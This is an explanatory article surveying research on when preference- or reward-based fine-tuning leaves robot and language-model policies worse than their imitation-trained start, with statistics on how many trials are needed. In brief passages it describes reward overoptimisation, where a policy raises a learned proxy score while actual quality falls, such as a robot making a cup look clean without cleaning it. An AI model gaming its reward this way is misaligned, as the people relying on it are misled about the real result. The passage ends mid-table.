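# When feedback-based fine-tuning leaves a policy worse than its imitation starting point

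## What does it mean for fine-tuning to leave a policy worse than it started?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The software that moves a robot arm is a policy that maps camera images and joint positions to motor commands. A language model is a policy in which the situation is a prompt and the action is a written reply. Developers often train both kinds of system in two stages. The policy first learns to imitate demonstrations, usually from people. The developers then collect feedback on what the policy does, as comparisons, ratings or scores, and adjust it to earn better feedback. This second stage is one form of fine-tuning.

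Fine-tuning on feedback is meant to improve a policy trained by imitation, and it often does, but sometimes the policy performs worse afterwards. The feedback may be wrong, or there may be too little of it. A score fitted to the feedback may rank bad behaviour above good, and the training procedure can also disrupt behaviour that was fine before. A decline is hard to detect because "worse" can mean several different things, and a few dozen trials are rarely enough to distinguish a modest loss from bad luck.

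### Imitation, then feedback

Roboticists call the imitation stage behaviour cloning (BC), and language-model researchers call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses recorded pairs of situation and action, and adjusts the policy π to raise the probability of the recorded actions. For control tasks, *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) defines this as choosing the π that maximises the sum of log π(action | state) over every step of every demonstration. The sum includes no reward. The resulting policy, before any training on feedback, is the starting policy and the baseline for judging whether fine-tuning helped or hurt.

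Feedback is supposed to overcome limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So in the most common version of the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers look at two responses to the same prompt, or two robot trajectories, and mark the better one. The two items and the label make up a preference pair. The label is only relative, so both answers may be wrong and the chosen one just less bad, as Lambert notes in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

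Turning such comparisons into a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every response a hidden score r:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Developers then fit a reward model r̂ by finding the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. For robots, Macuglia and colleagues apply the same preference model to whole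 trajectories, scoring each as a weighted sum of its features.

The designers want to maximise the true reward, but in most applications nobody can observe it directly. Training instead maximises a proxy reward r̂, given by the reward model.

Two methods dominate the last step, updating the policy, and both come from the same objective. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An update then makes responses that scored higher than expected more probable and the others less probable, with a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities. This cycle repeats many times. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs as if it were a classifier, without a separate reward model or freshly sampled responses.

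### The penalised objective and its solution

Maximising r̂ alone would let the policy drift anywhere, including to responses unlike any that the labellers judged. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving:

maximise E[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the starting policy. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, explains that the penalty keeps the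 policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

or in short π ∝ π_ref·exp(r̂/β), where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for r̂ and putting the result into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

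A smaller β lets an error in the reward model do more harm to the policy. Suppose the starting policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores B one unit higher. The optimal policy gives B with probability 0.23 when β = 1, 0.45 when β = 0.5, and above 0.999 when β = 0.1. The evidence for B is the same in all three cases, a one-unit difference in r̂. If that difference is an error and A is really the better answer, the policy with β = 1 is a little worse than the starting policy, while the policy with β = 0.1 almost always gives the wrong answer.

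DPO reads the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂ = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z(x), so every policy implies a reward function. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the difference between two responses to the same prompt matters, and the awkward term with Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss that remains is

−log σ(β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

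Minimising the DPO loss widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the optimum, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but a real PPO or DPO run has finite data and stops before reaching that optimum.

### Lasting losses, temporary dips and abilities outside the feedback

In the plainest sense, fine-tuning leaves a policy worse when the final policy does the intended task less well than the starting policy did. For example, a robot might place a cup successfully in 70 of 100 attempts after imitation but only 55 after fine-tuning, and more training does not restore the old rate.

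A temporary dip is a fall in performance below that of the starting policy that further training repairs. Whether it matters depends on where the training takes place. In a simulator, a dip wastes only computing time. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a controller for a hospital's heating and cooling, which learns from records of the existing system and then improves its energy use while running. Patients would have to endure poor heating or cooling during the dip, however good the final policy was.

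A policy can also improve on the task the labellers judged while losing abilities they never looked at. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, called this an "alignment tax". After RLHF, the models did worse than the original GPT-3 on the question-answering tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Mixing the PPO updates with training on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without lowering the labellers' ratings. But the comparison was with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the decline came from the feedback and how much from the supervised stage before it. The extra pretraining text could have repaired damage from either stage.

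Wang and colleagues, whose simulated walking and running policies often fell sharply before recovering, measure degradation as

(min(p1, p2, …) − p0)/p0,

where p0 is the performance of the starting policy and p1, p2 and so on are the results during fine-tuning. Take a policy that starts at 80% success, falls to 50%, climbs through 70% and ends at 90%. The measure is (50 − 80)/80, a fall of 37.5%, although the final policy is better than the first. So it captures the depth of the worst dip and is silent on whether the loss lasts. For that the same paper has a second number, final improvement, which puts the average over the last 10% of fine-tuning in place of the minimum. In the example, if performance holds at 90% over that last stretch, final improvement is +12.5%. A lasting loss shows up as a negative value of the second number. Neither number registers a lost ability unless somebody also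 tests that ability.

Noise also biases the minimum downward. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing, the true success rate stays at 50%, and an engineer tests ten checkpoints with 20 trials each. The worst of the ten will on average show about 33% success, and the measure will come out near −34%. Testing more checkpoints increases the bias. A deep dip in a single noisy curve is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the worst checkpoint needs a second round of trials to confirm the drop.

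### Worse than what?

The first comparison to make is between the fine-tuned policy and the original starting policy, with both tested together, because the original's old score may no longer hold. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same unchanged policy succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same initial conditions. If the researchers had fine-tuned it in the meantime and compared the result with the old 65%, they would have wrongly blamed the feedback for the drop. The paper recommends writing down the success criteria beforehand, matching the initial conditions with image overlays, and alternating the two policies within one session while the evaluator does not know which is running. For language models, the equivalent precaution is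 to fix the prompts and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

A second comparison separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Feedback brings new material, such as better responses, successful robot runs or human corrections, and a policy might improve just by imitating it. The control is therefore a policy given more imitation training on the same new data. Rafailov and colleagues included such a control, called Preferred-FT, which was trained with supervision on the chosen response of each pair and never saw the rejected one. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the supervised starting policy. DPO, from the same start and the same pairs, produced summaries that the judge preferred to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO reached 57%. On this task, then, the gain did not come from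 seeing more good text. The control also helps to diagnose failures. If the feedback-trained policy and the control both end below the start, the data is suspect, since a chosen response can be worse than what the starting policy already produced. If only the feedback-trained policy ends below the start, the cause is more likely the learned reward or the optimisation.

A rising proxy reward cannot replace either comparison, because it would rise almost regardless of whether the policy improved. At the starting policy the KL penalty is zero, so the objective equals the average of r̂ under that policy. The optimal policy scores at least as high on the objective after the penalty is subtracted, so its average r̂ cannot be lower. This holds for any r̂, including one fitted to coin flips. A rising curve therefore shows that the optimiser works but gives no information about the true reward, which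 can fall while the proxy rises (overoptimisation). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises against evaluating the final policy with a learned judge that supplied the training reward, because a robot might make a cup look clean without cleaning it.

An independent judge is better, but it still needs checking. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick winners, then asked people about some of the same comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the supervised starting policy's summaries to PPO's in 27% or 32% of cases, depending on the wording of its instructions, while people preferred them in 43%. With 122 human responses, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the human result is consistent with a tie, whereas GPT-4's results suggest a clear win for PPO.

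### How many trials a verdict takes

Suppose a policy has a true success rate p and an engineer runs n independent trials. The observed rate will scatter around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The scatter is widest at p = 0.5. With 20 trials it is 0.11 there, and the usual 95% margin, 1.96 standard errors, is ±22 points. Robot experiments live in this region: comparisons between policies typically rest on 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*

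A claim that fine-tuning made a policy worse compares two measured success rates, and both are noisy. Their variances add, so with equal numbers of trials the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of either rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a case in which one policy led another by 18 points after 20 evaluations of each. There was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the trailing policy was better.

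To plan a test, one fixes two error rates. The significance level, conventionally 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The power, conventionally 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size when it exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of trials in a form that, for two separate sets of trials, becomes

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)) / δ² per policy,

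where p0 and p1 are the two success rates, δ is the difference between them, and the z values for these conventions are 1.96 and 0.84. (The β in z_β is the chance of missing a real difference and has nothing to do with the KL weight.) Near 50% success each variance is about 0.25. For a drop of 5 points the sum is 7.85 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,570 trials per policy. For a drop of 10 points it is 7.85 × 0.5/0.01, or about 390. Halving the drop quadruples the work. A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, needs about 1,240 and 310.

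The same formula can be rearranged to give the smallest drop from a 50% starting rate that a test of a given size will detect 80% of the time. These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest tests.

| Trials per policy | 95% margin on one rate | Smallest fall from 50% detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | about 47 points |
| 20 | ±22 points | about 37 points |
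| 50 | ±14 points | about 26 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | about 19 points |
| 390 | ±5 points | about 10 points |
| 1,570 | ±2.5 points | about 5 points |

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to distinguish policies that differ by less than 10 points, because the margin of error on a single rate is about ±10 points with 100 episodes. But 100 trials per policy would detect a true 10-point drop only about 30% of the time, and 20 trials only about 10%. So when a small robot experiment finds "no significant difference" between the starting policy and the fine-tuned one, a loss of 10 or even 20 points is still quite possible.

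Pairing reduces the number of cases needed. Both policies are run from the same initial conditions, or both models are given the same questions, and the differences are analysed case by case. If the two sets of outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves and the 5-point test needs about 785 cases instead of 1,570. Pairing suits a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its starting policy because the two are likely to do badly on the same questions. With language models, averaging several answers to each question also helps. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so this averaging is usually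 worthwhile. Related questions, however, make the results less precise than they appear. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

Each robot trial takes somebody's time, so it is better to stop as soon as the evidence suffices. An ordinary test does not permit this, because adding trials after an inconclusive result and testing again raises the rate of false alarms above the stated 5%. Sequential tests account for the repeated looks in advance, and the one that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later method, which scores partial progress through the task instead of only success or failure, needed up to 70% fewer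 trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

All of these counts compare one trained policy with another. Fine-tuning is random, since the order of the data and the sampled responses differ from run to run, so a second run from the same starting policy can produce a different policy. Even 1,570 trials of each policy can only show that this particular fine-tuned policy is worse. To show that the method makes policies worse, an experimenter has to repeat the training with several random seeds and count each run as one observation of the method, however many trials it contains.

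## Which robot policies ended below the behaviour-cloned start, and which improved?

In robot experiments, reinforcement learning with a correct success signal produced the clearest losses in one study and some of the clearest gains in another. Most of the differences reported in experiments that used preferences are too small to be conclusive given the number of trials.

### Preferences from human corrections

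Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, compared six ways of using human corrections on one cloned policy. They started with OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large pretrained network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. They trained it by behaviour cloning on 300 demonstrations of four simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark. They then ran the policy while a person watched and took over with a hand controller when it got into trouble, which gave 50 trajectories per task. They labelled the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all the others as desirable.

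Two of the six methods, DAgger and Sirius, only imitate. Both clone the demonstrations and the new trajectories together, but Sirius gives extra weight to the human corrections. The other four also learn from mistakes. DPO needs preference pairs, and trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO) applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each action. HAPO, the paper's own method, is a reweighted KTO. OpenVLA picks each movement from a list of discrete steps, and an ordinary loss penalises a small error in that choice as much as a large one. HAPO converts the choices back into movements, then puts more weight on desirable actions that the policy predicts badly and on undesirable actions that it comes close to repeating.

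The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are averages over three tasks from a later experiment with altered scenes.

| Policy | Coffee | Stacking | Assembly | Square | Mean | Altered scenes | Original scenes, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44 | 46 | 44 | 28 | 40.5 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| DAgger | 42 | 50 | 36 | 28 | 39.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Sirius | 34 | 52 | 34 | 38 | 39.5 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
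| DPO | 52 | 46 | 28 | 22 | 37.0 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| TPO | 54 | 54 | 40 | 18 | 41.5 | 19.3 | 35.3 |
| KTO | 48 | 52 | 46 | 32 | 44.5 | 24.0 | 39.3 |
| HAPO | 60 | 54 | 46 | 32 | 48.0 | 28.0 | 45.3 |

(The paper prints a mean of 43.5% for KTO, but its four task results average 44.5%.)

Three methods finished below the start on the main test, and DPO finished lowest. Whether any of them really lost ground depends on the number of trials. The paper describes 50 trials under three seeds, which could mean 50 or 150 per task. Every rate is an even percentage, as 50 trials would produce, so 50 is the likelier reading. The standard error of a four-task mean is then

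¼ · √(Σ p(1 − p)/50),

or about 3.4 points for the starting policy. The difference between two such means has a standard error of about 4.8 points and a 95% margin of about ±9. DPO's fall of 3.5 points is well inside that margin, as are the smaller falls of DAgger and Sirius. So is HAPO's gain of 7.5. If there were 150 trials per task, the margin would shrink to about ±5.5. HAPO's gain would then hold up and DPO's loss still would not. Single tasks settle even less. DPO's drop from 44% to 28% on assembly is the largest on any of the four tasks, and its margin is ±19 points.

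The DPO result is also weak evidence of how well DPO would work with human preferences. A robot that has knocked over a stack can't return to the same moment and try another action, so it is hard to collect real pairs of good and bad actions from the same situation. The researchers instead made the rejected actions by adding Gaussian noise to the actions that the starting policy predicted. DPO therefore trained the policy to avoid random jitter, and the training pairs didn't include the mistakes that had made a person step in. Xia and colleagues attribute DPO's weak performance to this.

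The researchers altered the scenes by moving the target, changing the background or changing the texture of the blocks. They tuned the policy on 20 corrected trajectories from the new scene and 20 of the original demonstrations, then tested it in the new scene and the old one. In the new scenes, DPO fell by 7.3 points, just inside a margin of about ±8. In the old scenes, Sirius, an imitation method, fell the most, by 11.3 points against a margin of ±10, and DAgger fell by 8.7. The researchers attribute the forgetting to a mismatch between the demonstrations and the corrected trajectories, and to the lack of any term that holds the policy near its start. But the starting policy's rates are identical in the retest and the main test, so the researchers probably measured them only once. If that measurement was high by luck, every method would seem to have got worse.

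They repeated part of the comparison with π0-FAST, a stronger VLA that predicts several consecutive movements at a time. It began at 68% on the coffee task and 64% on stacking. TPO cut these to 48% and 52%, DAgger left them almost unchanged at 64% and 66%, and HAPO raised them to 76% and 74%. TPO's average fall of 16 points exceeds its margin of ±13.5, again assuming 50 trials. The data alone probably didn't cause the fall, because DAgger imitated the same corrected trajectories without a comparable loss. However, the simulated experiments include 21 comparisons between an average and the starting policy, and about one would pass a 5% test by chance. Two did, TPO here and Sirius in the retest. TPO's loss is the study's most likely case of harm from preference training, but the experiment needs to be repeated.

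On a real arm, the same method tended to improve the policy instead. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA by behaviour cloning on 100 demonstrations of fitting a square piece onto a stick, collected 20 corrected trajectories, and tested each policy 20 times in the familiar scene and in each of three altered ones. Averaged over the four conditions, the starting policy succeeded 31% of the time, TPO 45% and HAPO 56%. With a margin of ±13.5 points, HAPO's 25-point gain is clear and TPO's 14-point gain is borderline. TPO gained 5 points on one further task and lost 5 on another, a difference of one success in 20 trials each time.

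### Preferences computed from an expert

Because human preference labels were scarce, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) computed them in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They recorded mediocre policies on six simulated tasks from MetaWorld, a robot-arm benchmark, and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. They then used value estimates from an expert policy, trained to 100% success, to choose which of two segments was closer to optimal behaviour. Their method, CPL, first trains a policy to imitate all the segments, then makes the actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in rejected segments.

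The imitation baseline first clones all the segments, then trains further on only the preferred ones, like the Preferred-FT control in the DPO experiments. CPL beat this baseline by 3 to 30 points in all 24 comparisons, which covered six tasks, two kinds of input and two datasets.

P-IQL was the only preference method that trailed the imitation baseline. It fits a reward model to the labels and then searches for the policy that maximises that reward, using only recorded data. On the button-pressing task, it scored 16.2% against 21.6% for imitation with the smaller dataset, and 19.5% against 21.4% with the larger one. The first P-IQL figure has a spread of ±5.4 across runs, so neither gap is firm. P-IQL also skipped the cloning stage that CPL and the baseline went through, so its low score is not evidence that feedback damaged a cloned policy.

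The scoring rule would tend to hide a fall below the cloned starting point. Hejna and colleagues averaged each method's success over neighbouring checkpoints and over runs, then reported the highest point of the resulting curve, reasoning that a developer can stop training before overfitting sets in. A policy that improved for a while and then sank below its start would still be scored on its best stretch. The highest point could even lie in the cloning phase, before any preference had affected the policy. The results therefore describe what contrastive preference learning (CPL) can achieve with a well-chosen stopping point.

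CPL was also tested on human labels, using D4RL, a collection of recorded control data. That test compared it with other preference methods, not with imitation, so the evidence that CPL improves on imitation comes from experiments with computed labels, which have none of the lapses and disagreements of human judges.

### Reinforcement learning on task success

Fine-tuning can ruin a robot policy even when a simulator checks task success directly, with no reward model to introduce errors. In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single VLA by behaviour cloning on 25 MetaWorld tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. They then fine-tuned it on five new tasks, one after another, using PPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To limit forgetting, they also trained it on the original demonstrations after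 each new task. The table compares this baseline, PPO-Replay, with their method, iRe-VLA.

| MetaWorld tasks | Starting policy | PPO-Replay | iRe-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 original tasks | 83% | 69% | 83% |
| Button press (practised) | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer open (practised) | 48% | 24% | 84% |
| Door open (practised) | 40% | 32% | 84% |
| Window open (practised) | 32% | 4% | 80% |
| Window close (practised) | 28% | 36% | 96% |
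| 10 tasks never practised | 51% | 39% | 80% |

PPO-Replay did worse on the original tasks, on the unpractised ones and on three of the five it had practised. In a second benchmark, Franka Kitchen, success rates fell on six of seven tasks. Success at opening the microwave fell from 70% to 35%, and only the sliding door task improved, from 86% to 96%.

These losses are too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. The success rates on the five practised tasks are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per task. If the original tasks also had 25 trials each, the fall from 83% to 69% has a margin of error of about ±5 points. But the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the evidence against PPO as a method is weaker.

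The learning curves suggest that the damage occurred in the vision-language backbone, the large pretrained part that interprets images and text. Success dropped in four of the five practised tasks when PPO could adjust the whole model, but it did not collapse when the researchers froze the backbone and let PPO train only the small action head on top. They suspect that noisy reinforcement learning updates corrupted what the backbone had learned in pretraining. Poor early value estimates from a newly added critic, the component that predicts future reward, could do similar harm.

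iRe-VLA builds on this finding by alternating two stages. First PPO trains the action head with the backbone frozen. Then supervised learning trains the whole model on the successes that PPO found, together with the original demonstrations. Freezing the backbone in both stages lowered performance, so the backbone did need to learn from the new experience, but through imitation. On a real arm, cloned from 2,000 demonstrations, the scheme used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. It raised success at picking up eggplants and carrots from 35% to 80% after about an hour of practice on each new task. Success on the original tasks held steady. There was no standard reinforcement-learning run to compare with, because training the full model exceeded what the local computer could handle.

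PPO can update a VLA's backbone without ruining the policy. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied it to OpenVLA on one simulated task, putting a named object on a plate. Training randomly combined sixteen objects with sixteen table surfaces. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of OpenVLA by behaviour cloning on 16,000 motion-planner trajectories, the point at which more demonstrations stopped helping.

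The PPO policy succeeded in 93.8% of episodes under training conditions, against 78.1% for the cloned policy. It also had the higher success rate in all 15 tests with changed conditions, averaging 75% against 55%. The gap was widest in awkward physical situations. PPO succeeded in 80% of episodes and cloning in 34% when the arm began in an unfamiliar pose, and in 75% and 29% when the object jumped to a new place mid-episode. The planner's demonstrations probably never included such mishaps, and the cloned policy tended to continue without correcting for them. PPO's training had included failed grasps, and it learned to try again. Its advantage was smaller under visual disturbances. With a strong texture laid over the object, plate and arm, it completed 63% of episodes against 56%, although it grasped the object slightly less often.

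Liu and colleagues tried preference training on the same task, using the trajectory-wise form of DPO (the TPO of the Xia experiments) with preferences inferred from the simulator's reward. It performed worse than PPO, as did group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each trajectory against others in its group and has no critic. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward gave DPO too little information to distinguish between trajectories, and that its recorded data differed from what the robot encountered when acting on its own.

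PPO started from a version of OpenVLA warmed up on only 140 demonstrations, but the policy it beat was a separate one, so none of this was a before-and-after test. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and added the missing comparison. Their cloned policy was better than the original study's, although it used just 2,000 demonstrations and far fewer training steps. It scored 82% in training conditions and 62% in changed ones. PPO from the warmed-up model still did better, scoring 92% and 77% after two million steps. Its advantage in changed conditions shrank from about 20 points to 15, so part of the original gap came from a weaker imitation baseline.

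Poyarkov and colleagues also ran PPO directly from the cloned policy for one million steps. Success rose from 82% to 87% in training conditions and from 62% to 69% in changed conditions. The first gain is within the noise, even if we assume a generous number of test episodes. The second gain, measured over at least 960 episodes per policy with a margin of about ±4 points, is the most direct evidence in either study that reinforcement learning improved a competent cloned policy. But in the tests that changed positions and poses, success rose only from 46% to 51%, while PPO from the weaker warmed-up model reached 82% with twice as much PPO training. They suggest that a model fitted closely to demonstrations is harder to change with reinforcement learning.

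Some of their other runs finished below the cloned policy but had not started from it. PPO from the warmed-up model reached 75% in training conditions after one million steps, 7 points below the cloned policy, and later passed it. A variant with a KL penalty towards the cloned policy reached 93% and 77% in the same number of steps when the KL weight began at 0.6, but only 68% and 52% with a weight of 0.1. The 0.1 run failed to reach the cloned policy's level rather than falling from it. It also scored below PPO with no penalty, though chance may explain part of that difference because each setting had only one or two training runs.

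### Reward source, practice and the quality of the start

The table compares the main experiments. Poyarkov and colleagues used episodes of 80 steps, so one million steps is 12,500 attempts at the task.

| Experiment | Start | Feedback | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, OpenVLA in simulation | 40.5% | Human corrections | 50 trajectories per task | 37.0% to 48.0%, depending on method |
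| Xia and colleagues, real arm | 31% | Human corrections | 20 trajectories | TPO 45%, HAPO 56% |
| Hejna and colleagues, CPL | Cloned from mediocre recordings | Preferences computed from an expert | 2,500 or 20,000 segments | Above the imitation control in 24 of 24 comparisons |
| Guo and colleagues, PPO-Replay | 83% on original tasks | Success or failure in simulation | Practice on five new tasks in turn | 69% on original tasks |
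| Liu and colleagues, PPO | Warmed up on 140 demonstrations | Simulator reward for grasping and placing | Over 0.4 million steps | 94%, against 78% for a separate cloned policy |
| Poyarkov and colleagues, PPO from the cloned policy | 82%, or 62% in changed conditions | Simulator reward for progress | 12,500 attempts | 87%, or 69% in changed conditions |

Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both fine-tuned a VLA with PPO, using a simulator that rewarded real progress on the task. Guo's policy got worse, while Liu's ended far ahead of the imitation-trained policy it was compared with. The source of the reward therefore doesn't explain the difference, and a policy can get worse even when the reward is correct. A likelier explanation is how much each policy had to retain. Guo's was trained on tasks one after another while 25 older tasks depended on the same weights. Liu's had only one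 task to learn and was trained on all its objects and tables together. The models and PPO settings also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

The choice of test also favoured Liu and colleagues' result. They measured pick-and-place under many conditions but did not check whether OpenVLA could still do the other things it had learned in pretraining, so a policy that had lost those skills could have passed every test. Guo's largest body of evidence for harm came from that kind of check.

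The amount of feedback differs between studies by a factor of hundreds. Xia and colleagues used fifty corrected trajectories and got small, mostly uncertain changes, while PPO on pick-and-place had thousands of attempts. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a human correction shows what to do instead and so carries more information than a single success signal. Improvement was also possible with little feedback, since HAPO made its one secure gain on the real arm with 20 trajectories.

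A policy that starts with a low success rate has more room to improve and can fall by fewer points. That helps explain why PPO's gains looked so large after a warm-up of 140 demonstrations but were only a few points when the policy was already at 82%. A weak policy can still get worse, as in Guo's experiment, where success at opening a window fell from 32% to 4% even though the policy had practised that task.

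## Which language models ended below the supervised start, and which improved?

Language models usually improve on their supervised start when the comparisons are sound and the optimisation is moderate. Experimenters have made them worse than that start by optimising too hard against a decent reward model or by training on a poor judge's choices. In other cases, people approved of the fine-tuned model's answers more often, although they were no more correct.

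### Summaries under light and heavy optimisation

An early experiment produced both a large gain and a collapse on the same task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model, and ran PPO with a KL penalty, weighted at 0.05, for diverging from the supervised policy. The labellers had detailed instructions and regular corrections. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

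Labellers scored each policy by comparing its summaries with those written by Reddit users. They preferred the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times that size. Some of the gain came from length, because the fine-tuned models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to prefer those. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the fine-tuned and supervised models. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of new demonstrations, so it is unknown how well imitation would have done with the same hours of labelling.

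InstructGPT made similar gains on general instructions while declining on other benchmarks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers preferred the final models to the supervised ones, and preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Stiennon and colleagues tested where the gains stop by training a series of summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' preference fell, until the summaries were worse than the supervised model's and the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 are long, clumsy and full of odd phrasing, but they still convey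 the gist of the post.

The two policies behind the paper's main results had divergences of only 14 and 18 from the supervised model. Over a 48-token summary, the longest the task allowed, a divergence of 18 means that each token the policy chose was typically about 1.5 times as probable as under the supervised model. At a divergence of 250, each token was typically about 180 times as probable. The documented collapse happened at more than ten times the divergence of the successful policies, and with an older reward model.

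The researchers also generated many summaries from the supervised model and kept whichever scored highest. When they selected by ROUGE, a cruder score that measures word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked with fewer summaries to choose from and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model.

### Flawed demonstrations and flawed comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues had careful labellers and a task that people can judge in a minute. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, instead studied a supervisor that makes frequent mistakes in both stages. They used tasks with known answers so that they could measure the damage. To produce realistic errors, they had a small language model supervise a larger one in most experiments.

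The small model was first trained on correct demonstrations, then wrote demonstrations for new prompts, and many of those demonstrations were wrong. A second copy of the small model, with an output layer for choosing between two responses, served as the judge. It was trained on pairs of a correct demonstration and a poorer answer from a half-trained version of the small model. The larger model was trained to imitate the flawed demonstrations and became the starting policy. In each later round, the policy wrote two answers to every prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs.

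The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; BIRD, in which the model writes database queries; and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe ones that the model should refuse. GSM8K and BIRD have checkable answers, while for SaferPaca, GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer. The last column below gives the approximate range of results, including the starting point, over six rounds of DPO and of the researchers' own method, iterative label refinement (ILR).

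| Task | Supervisor | Trained model | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 35–39% correct |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66–72% correct |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36–44% correct |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59–67% win rate |

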